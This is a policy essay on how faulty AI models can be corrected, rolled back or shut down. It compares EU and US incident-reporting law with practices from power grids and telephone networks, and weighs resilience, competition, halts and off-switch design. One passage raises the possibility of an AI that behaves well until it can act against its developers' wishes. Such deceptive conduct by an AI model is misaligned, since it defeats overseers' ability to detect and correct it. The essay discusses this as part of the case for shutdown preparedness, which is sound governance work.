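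An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A fault that nobody has yet connected with such harm does not qualify. For example, the routing error that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 would probably not have been reportable on the published facts.

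The reporting duty formally began in August 2026, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them come later. The Commission consulted on draft guidance on the duty in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the amended law in the summer of 2026.

Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A report can therefore reach the Commission even when no high-risk system is involved, but only if the harm is serious.

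California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report safety incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

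Both laws aim at catastrophes. California's list of incidents includes death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model or by the theft of a model's weights. It would not include a model giving thousands of bank customers wrong advice. A developer that fails to report a listed incident risks a fine, but California's law does not let the state order the model off the market.

### The federal position in the United States

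No general federal law lets the US government withdraw a faulty AI model from public use. The government removed Claude from the Pentagon under procurement laws, which apply to agencies and their contractors but not to other customers.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them. An auditor may find a fault that users cannot see, but the voluntary accord gives the government no legal power to make a company act on the finding.

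*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, when blocking a model is easy but regulators know little about its effects, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three was law by 4 December 2026.

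### A bank with a faulty model

Suppose an EU bank uses a hosted model to answer customers who complain about refused loans. In December 2026 an employee discovers that the model has been wrongly telling some of them that it is too late to take their case to an ombudsman. The model comes from an outside company that is not on DORA's list of critical suppliers.

| Who | What they can do | What they lack |
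|---|---|---|
| The bank | Switch off the service, correct the replies it has sent and move to another model | Any way to repair the model for other deployers |
| The model provider | Repair, roll back or withdraw the model | A clear duty to warn every deployer about an ordinary fault |
| The financial supervisor | Order the bank to end practices that break financial rules | Power to make this model provider change its model |
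| The national AI authority | Order the correction or withdrawal of a system that breaks the AI Act | A high-risk rule in force that it could apply |
| The European Commission | Request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model | A report that would tell it about the fault |

Only the bank can act the same day. Banking and consumer law may require it to put right what it told customers, regardless of which software wrote the replies. If it had classed complaint handling as a critical or important function, it should have a tested exit plan. If not, it may have to look for a replacement while complaints pile up.

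The AI Act's duties to stop and correct AI systems would probably not apply to this service even after December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, but this service answers complaints about loan decisions, which is a different task. The service would be more likely to count as high-risk if the model also recommended which refusals to reverse. If it did count as high-risk, the bank would have to suspend it and inform the authorities if it endangered people's rights from December 2027 onwards. Companies that supply parts for high-risk systems will also have to agree in writing what information and technical help they give, and the 2026 amendments added fines for those that do not.

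DORA requires banks to report major technology incidents, but it defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a system and harms its data or services. That definition fits a cyberattack or an outage better than a wrong answer from a system that is working normally. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance would leave most reporting on high-risk AI in finance to DORA and require a report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. A silent failure that falls outside DORA's definition and does not breach fundamental rights could therefore go unreported under both laws, even in a high-risk system.

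The bank could complain to the Commission about the model provider. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a procedure that opened in July for companies that build systems on these models. It covers breaches of the model provider's own duties, such as failing to supply technical documentation or, for the most capable models, failing to assess systemic risks. A wrong answer about a deadline is not in itself a breach, but the complaint might succeed if the provider had left a known limitation out of its documentation.

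Finding the other organisations that use the model would be harder, because the model provider and its cloud hosts may not know what their customers have built. System providers must now make sure people know they are dealing with AI where this is not obvious, but the transparency rules do not require them to name the model.

Financial supervisors have the closest thing to a register. DORA requires every financial firm to keep a list of its technology service contracts and report it to the authorities, so supervisors could search for the provider's name. The search would show which firms buy from the company, but not necessarily which version of the model they run. It could also miss firms that use the model inside another supplier's software, because the rules on recording subcontractors focus on services that support critical or important functions. DORA doesn't cover hospitals, schools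 or housing associations. A housing association that answers tenants' complaints with the same model might learn of the fault only when one of its tenants misses a deadline.

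## Which governance lessons from older infrastructure apply to AI

The bank and the housing association could use the same faulty model for months without either learning that the other used it. People who run power grids and telephone networks have developed six practices for such problems: enforceable standards, independent investigations, lists of who depends on a system, open interfaces, planned partial shutdowns and rehearsed restarts. Each worked only under certain conditions, some of which AI meets better than the older networks did.

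### Enforceable reliability standards

Reliability rules work when inspectors can measure compliance and act before a failure. Great Britain can keep a generator disconnected until it passes a voltage test. Spain also had a clear numerical rule on reactive power, but generators faced no consequences for breaking it.

A regulator could measure how long a provider takes to return to an earlier model version, or how often its service stops. Correctness is harder to measure. Suppose a rule allows a model to get 1 percent of questions wrong. An inspector who asks 299 questions and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the model complies, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. But the result covers only questions of that kind, and the inspector has to repeat the test for each new version.

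A tool that does well in careful tests can still fail when conditions change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

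It is therefore easier to enforce standards for how an AI system is corrected than for whether its outputs are correct. A rule could set a maximum rollback time and a minimum notice period, and require a tested fallback. Public bodies can also write such terms into their contracts. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* recommends doing this before a system is embedded, because safeguards are far harder to demand afterwards. But a contract protects only one buyer. ARI (2026), which wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, argues that existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks across the whole sector.

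### Independent incident investigation

An investigation needs records that the companies involved cannot withhold. Investigators of the 2003 blackout could explain FirstEnergy's failure because they had records from the utility, its neighbours and the regional coordinator. The panel on the Iberian blackout, by contrast, struggled to get data from several Spanish companies.

AI does not reliably meet that condition. Anthropic itself wrote the main accounts of Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026. To check them, an outsider would need logs from the provider, the cloud host and the deployer, as well as customers' conversations, which may contain private information.

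AI is easier to investigate than a power grid in one respect, because engineers can send the same request to the same model a thousand times but cannot repeat a blackout on a live grid. To make this possible, the provider would have to keep the software and settings it used to run each release, as well as the model's weights. Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the routing, the server settings and a compiler, so an investigator who loaded the same weights onto healthy servers would have found nothing wrong.

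### Registers of dependents and trial switch-offs

ICANN was able to postpone its first change of the DNS root key in time because some resolvers reported which keys they trusted. Australia's mobile operators had no such reports to use when they planned their 3G shutdown. A register of the systems that depend on a network works if those systems identify themselves, or if the network's owner can find them safely before the actual shutdown.

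The provider of a hosted model starts with a better list than the Australian operators had, because every request comes from an account. A trial switch-off, which software engineers call a brownout, could reveal some of the dependents behind those accounts. Several weeks before retiring a model, the provider would refuse requests to it for an hour and then restore it. A developer who had missed the warning email would see the error while the old model was still available.

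A longer trial finds more of the programs that depend on the model. A program that uses the model once a day, at a random time, has a 1 in 24 chance of failing during a one-hour trial. A full day's trial would certainly catch that program, but only about one in 30 programs that run once a month. Some programs would return a default answer instead of reporting the error. The provider could still find those in its log of refused requests and contact the account holders.

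A trial can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example if a medical service fails for an hour. Providers could exempt deployers that register a critical use and submit a plan for leaving the model. This would give deployers a reason to declare their dependence, as with the Pentagon's exemptions. The register would need protection, since an attacker could use it to learn which hospitals rely on which model.

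In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky wants to map and stress-test the infrastructure that AI runs on so that one component's failure does not spread. A map of data centres and networks would help with outages but would not show who is using a model that gives wrong answers.

### Open interfaces and supplier choice

The *Carterfone* decision let customers attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's lines. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* reports that the number of equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. The share of equipment that local Bell companies bought from AT&T's own manufacturer fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, after AT&T was broken up. A connection simple enough to standardise and a legal right to use it made these changes possible.

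AI partly meets the technical condition. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that MCP, a shared protocol for connecting models to other software, lowers switching costs. But products that use MCP still handle model selection and logins partly in their own way. Two models that accept the same request can also give different answers, whereas a new telephone plugged into a standard jack did the same job as the old one.

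The right of access is weaker. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool used Claude by default, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their main competitor. The paper notes that Anthropic also had a competing tool, Claude Code. It proposes that providers give similar customers the same price, speed and quality, including the provider's own products.

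Such a rule needs exceptions, and Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse criminals or slow spammers. A safety exception would matter for correction, because a provider may need to cut off one dangerous use of a model at once. Somebody would have to judge whether the safety reason was genuine. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* says the 1996 US telecommunications law turned the FCC into a "referee adjudicating among battling interests", for instance over whether connection fees were fair.

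### Partial shutdown in a planned order

Load shedding works when a grid is short of power and operators can quickly disconnect customers in an order chosen beforehand. AI providers meet these conditions well if they run short of computing capacity, because they can refuse requests account by account and each refusal frees capacity for someone else.

A faulty model is a different problem, because disconnecting some users does not improve the answers that others get. Users should also be disconnected in a different order. The table gives invented figures for the harm per hour in four services that share one faulty model.

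| Service | Harm if the model keeps running | Harm if it stops | Harm avoided by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage, with nurses ready to take over | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Bank card enquiries | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Photo captions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Water treatment, with no trained operators | 20 | 60 | −40 |

In a shortage, the provider should cut off the photo captions first, then the bank, and then the hospital, because this order does the least harm. If the model is faulty, the hospital should be the first to stop using it. The water plant should keep it running under close watch until operators or another model can take over, since stopping would do more harm than the fault.

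A provider cannot work out this order alone, because it rarely knows what its customers use the model for or whether they have a fallback. Deployers would have to supply that information in advance and keep it current. Many would be tempted to exaggerate the harm of losing service, so the provider or a regulator would need to check a sample of their claims.

### Rehearsed fallback and restart

Britain's tested black-start stations and the Spanish ones that could not run when needed both suggest that someone must have a duty to maintain the fallback and regularly prove that it works.

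Restarting a model is easier than restarting a grid, since the provider only has to load the weights onto working servers. The harder part is handling the thousands of programs that may repeat their failed requests at once, much as recovering AT&T switches sent out their backlogs in 1990. Providers can prevent this by restoring access to customers in groups, and they can practise doing so.

Electricity and AI can also depend on each other during a grid restart. If a grid operator's black-start plan uses a hosted model, the plan may need a data centre that is still without power. The operator should therefore rehearse with the model, the public internet and the usual telephone network switched off. Most deployers lack anything like NESO's annual exercise, and the research on lost skills does not yet show how often their staff would need to practise.

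### Where the comparison fails

Models change much faster than the networks these practices were developed for. Lawrence observes that OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone companies upgrade their network technology once or twice a decade. North America's first enforceable grid standards took effect almost four years after the 2003 blackout. At the model retirement rate Casey and colleagues report, a deployer would replace its model about four times in that period. Rules would therefore last longer if they applied to a deployer's service, whichever model it uses.

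Unlike a telephone network, which carries what people say, a model composes the answer. A neutrality rule can make a provider treat two banks equally without making either bank's answers correct. A model also lacks a single measure, like a power grid's frequency, that immediately shows that something is wrong.

Unlike with a grid or a hosted model, nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program for running such models on people's own machines. The program can fit a quantised model with 7 billion weights into an ordinary computer's memory.

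Even so, a few organisations influence how people get and run these models. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, in February 2026. Individual contributors made about 65 percent of accepted changes to the program in its earliest quarters and about 30 percent by 2026. Lee and colleagues regard this as a concentration of control, but it could also make problems easier to correct. Hugging Face could stop offering a faulty model, and a program such as llama.cpp could warn users who load it, although neither step would reach a machine that never updates its software.

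AI's main advantage over older infrastructure is that it can be replaced quickly. Consolidated Edison took 79 years to end its direct-current service, while many developers can change models by editing six lines of code. Some of the slow, cautious rules from older networks are therefore unnecessary for simple programs, but organisations that have built approvals, staffing and habits around AI still need them.

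### Resilience first

Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before mistakes become too costly to reverse, and they think the current momentum behind AI investment is strong enough to cover the expense. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society and believe institutions need serious reform to cope.

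Resilience is useful mainly because it does not depend on predicting what will go wrong. A hospital that can work without AI can cope with losing it, whether the cause is a faulty update, a power cut or a supplier's bankruptcy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with restricting access to powerful models, which relies on a single chokepoint. They cite the response to early internet worms, when companies improved browsers, tested software automatically and paid people to report flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to the internet.

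That essay mainly concerns people who misuse AI, such as hackers, so the history it recounts does not show that the same approach would catch silent failures. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration for protecting industrial control systems. The length of the list illustrates the problem, since someone must adopt and fund each recommendation.

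### Competition and utility-style regulation

Mir argues that losing a vital service through one company's error can harm people as much as a government-ordered internet shutdown. In this view, backup plans address the effects of such failures but not their cause, which is reliance on a few companies.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose applying rules from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities to AI. They imagine a single model for certain medical diagnoses that gives plausible but wrong answers. In normal times, competing models or regulators might catch the error, but if only one company could supply the model in a pandemic, the result could be catastrophic.

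Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. For example, a US law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake, so they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similarly separating cloud computing from models and applications. They consider this easier to enforce than a neutrality rule, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns. They also recommend rules that make it easier to switch providers, like those that let people keep their telephone number.

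They want these rules early because an established industry has more power to block them, which is how they read Collingridge's dilemma. To the objection that too little is known, they reply that the market's structure is already clear, even if the technology keeps changing.

Separation makes failures harder to correct, a drawback they do not discuss in this connection. A company that runs the servers, the model and the application can compare its own logs when something fails. If the law divided it into three companies, investigators would need access to all three sets of records. A separation rule would therefore work better if the companies also had a duty to share data after an incident.

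### A prepared shutdown or a halt

Some people expect AI to cause severe and irreversible harm, perhaps through a system that behaves well until it can act against its developers' wishes. If they are right, waiting for clear evidence is a mistake, because the evidence and the harm could come at the same time. The ability to stop AI on a large scale would have to exist beforehand, including legal authority, a list of sites, an agreed order for stopping them, and communications that do not depend on AI.

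A prepared shutdown deals with existing dependence on AI and leaves the systems running until an emergency. A halt to development would instead stop companies from training more capable models, which would prevent dependence on systems that do not yet exist but leave today's models in use. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI companies have themselves recently called for slower development of their most advanced models.

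Kapoor and Narayanan object that such controls tend to expand. Nuclear agreements were somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would eventually have to restrict open models, customers' access to hosted ones, and perhaps research. Kapoor and colleagues do accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

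The objection is weaker against a prepared shutdown than against a permanent ban. Large data centres are easy to find and draw a lot of power, so a government could stop most hosted AI within its borders, though small models would keep running on laptops. Whether that would be enough depends on which systems pose the danger. A shutdown would also stop the models that hospitals and utilities use, so the plan would need the fallbacks that supporters of resilience recommend.

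### Dependence and human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if no model is faulty. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A café supplies coffee because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, wages fall as a share of the economy, and businesses and governments have less reason to serve people.

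Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think voters might fail to stop this, because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion.

A rollback or a spare supplier can't fix this, since each model may be doing exactly what its deployer wants. A fallback helps only if it also leaves people with real decisions to make. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

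*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests the process would be slower, because adoption in high-stakes work lags decades behind invention, largely due to safety concerns. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on rapid change, but slow adoption would give people more time to notice and respond. Their argument would be more convincing if organisations kept giving up human control even where AI performed no better, or if governments that relied less on workers' taxes became less responsive to voters.

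### Markets as a safeguard

Others think that competition already keeps models replaceable. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal companies score 5,000, and five score 2,000. The score for AI model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years.

Customers have also switched models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies handled only 23 percent. The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, but that difference can't plausibly explain such a large drop. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent of 170 active chatbot users used at least two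 models.

However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data excludes large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and that companies with validated systems probably move more slowly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11 percent of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Companies tend to add providers rather than replace them. Adding providers still helps with correction, because a company that has already approved another model can move work to it quickly.

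*State of AI* (2026) found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which suggests that price alone rarely makes customers switch. This is weak evidence of lock-in, since expensive models are often better. Ramzanali and Rajan warn instead of a "serial monopoly", in which the leader keeps changing but each one has market power for a while. Customers could then leave any single provider and still depend on whichever was ahead.

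### Whether more suppliers mean fewer shared faults

Supporters of competition are probably right that several suppliers are safer than one when there is an outage or a contract dispute, as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests. The case is weaker for wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Deployers could measure how often two suppliers fail together by sending both a random sample of real requests and having people check the answers. The share of errors common to both would give an estimate of β for wrong answers, and outage records would give one for interruptions. If most errors were shared, a bank would gain more from paying staff to check a sample of replies than from buying another model. The test should include new versions, since companies may copy one another's methods and make their models more alike.

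### Stability or fast correction

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats any interruption of the data centres that run AI as a threat to national security. People worried about dangerous models want to be able to interrupt them quickly. The disagreement depends partly on three quantities. Let q be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the hourly harm it does if it is real, and D the hourly harm of stopping. Stopping is better when

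q × H > D.

If q is 20 percent and D is 10, the model should stop only if a real fault would do more than 50 units of harm an hour. If trained staff can take over and reduce D to 2, the threshold falls to 10. Preparing for interruptions therefore reduces the harm done by fast correction, so resilience and shutdown plans support each other more than their advocates' disagreements suggest. People who expect catastrophe set H very high, which justifies stopping even when q is small.

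Providers could supply much of the missing evidence by recording how long each fault lasted, what harm it did and what the repair broke. They could also release urgent repairs to randomly chosen groups at different speeds, provided the delay was safe. A drill with a real deployer would give a better estimate of D than a survey, because people tend to misjudge how they would manage without AI. None of this would measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so that part of the disagreement would remain.

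### Whether an off-switch creates a new danger

The power to shut off a dangerous AI model can also be used to shut off a useful one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that network connections let infrastructure operators control equipment remotely but also gave attackers new ways in. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warns companies to ask who ultimately controls their models, because a foreign government could cut off access. Ramzanali and Rajan say a dominant provider already has a "kill switch" over customers who become competitors. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control.

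These risks depend on the switch's design. A stop button inside a utility affects only that utility, while a national switch could affect everyone. A national switch could require two of three independent organisations to agree. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and a 95 percent chance of being available in an emergency. An attacker would then have about a 0.03 percent chance of controlling two, and there would be a 99.3 percent chance that at least two were available, so the arrangement is safer and more dependable than a single key holder. The calculation fails if one government can pressure all three organisations or if they share the same software.

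Security teams could test such a switch by trying to trigger it without permission, and drills could show whether the key holders respond in time. Political misuse is harder to test for, and the best evidence would be a public record of each time a government or provider cut off a model, with the stated reason and a later independent judgement of whether it was justified. If unjustified cut-offs were common, that would favour local switches and short time limits on any central order.
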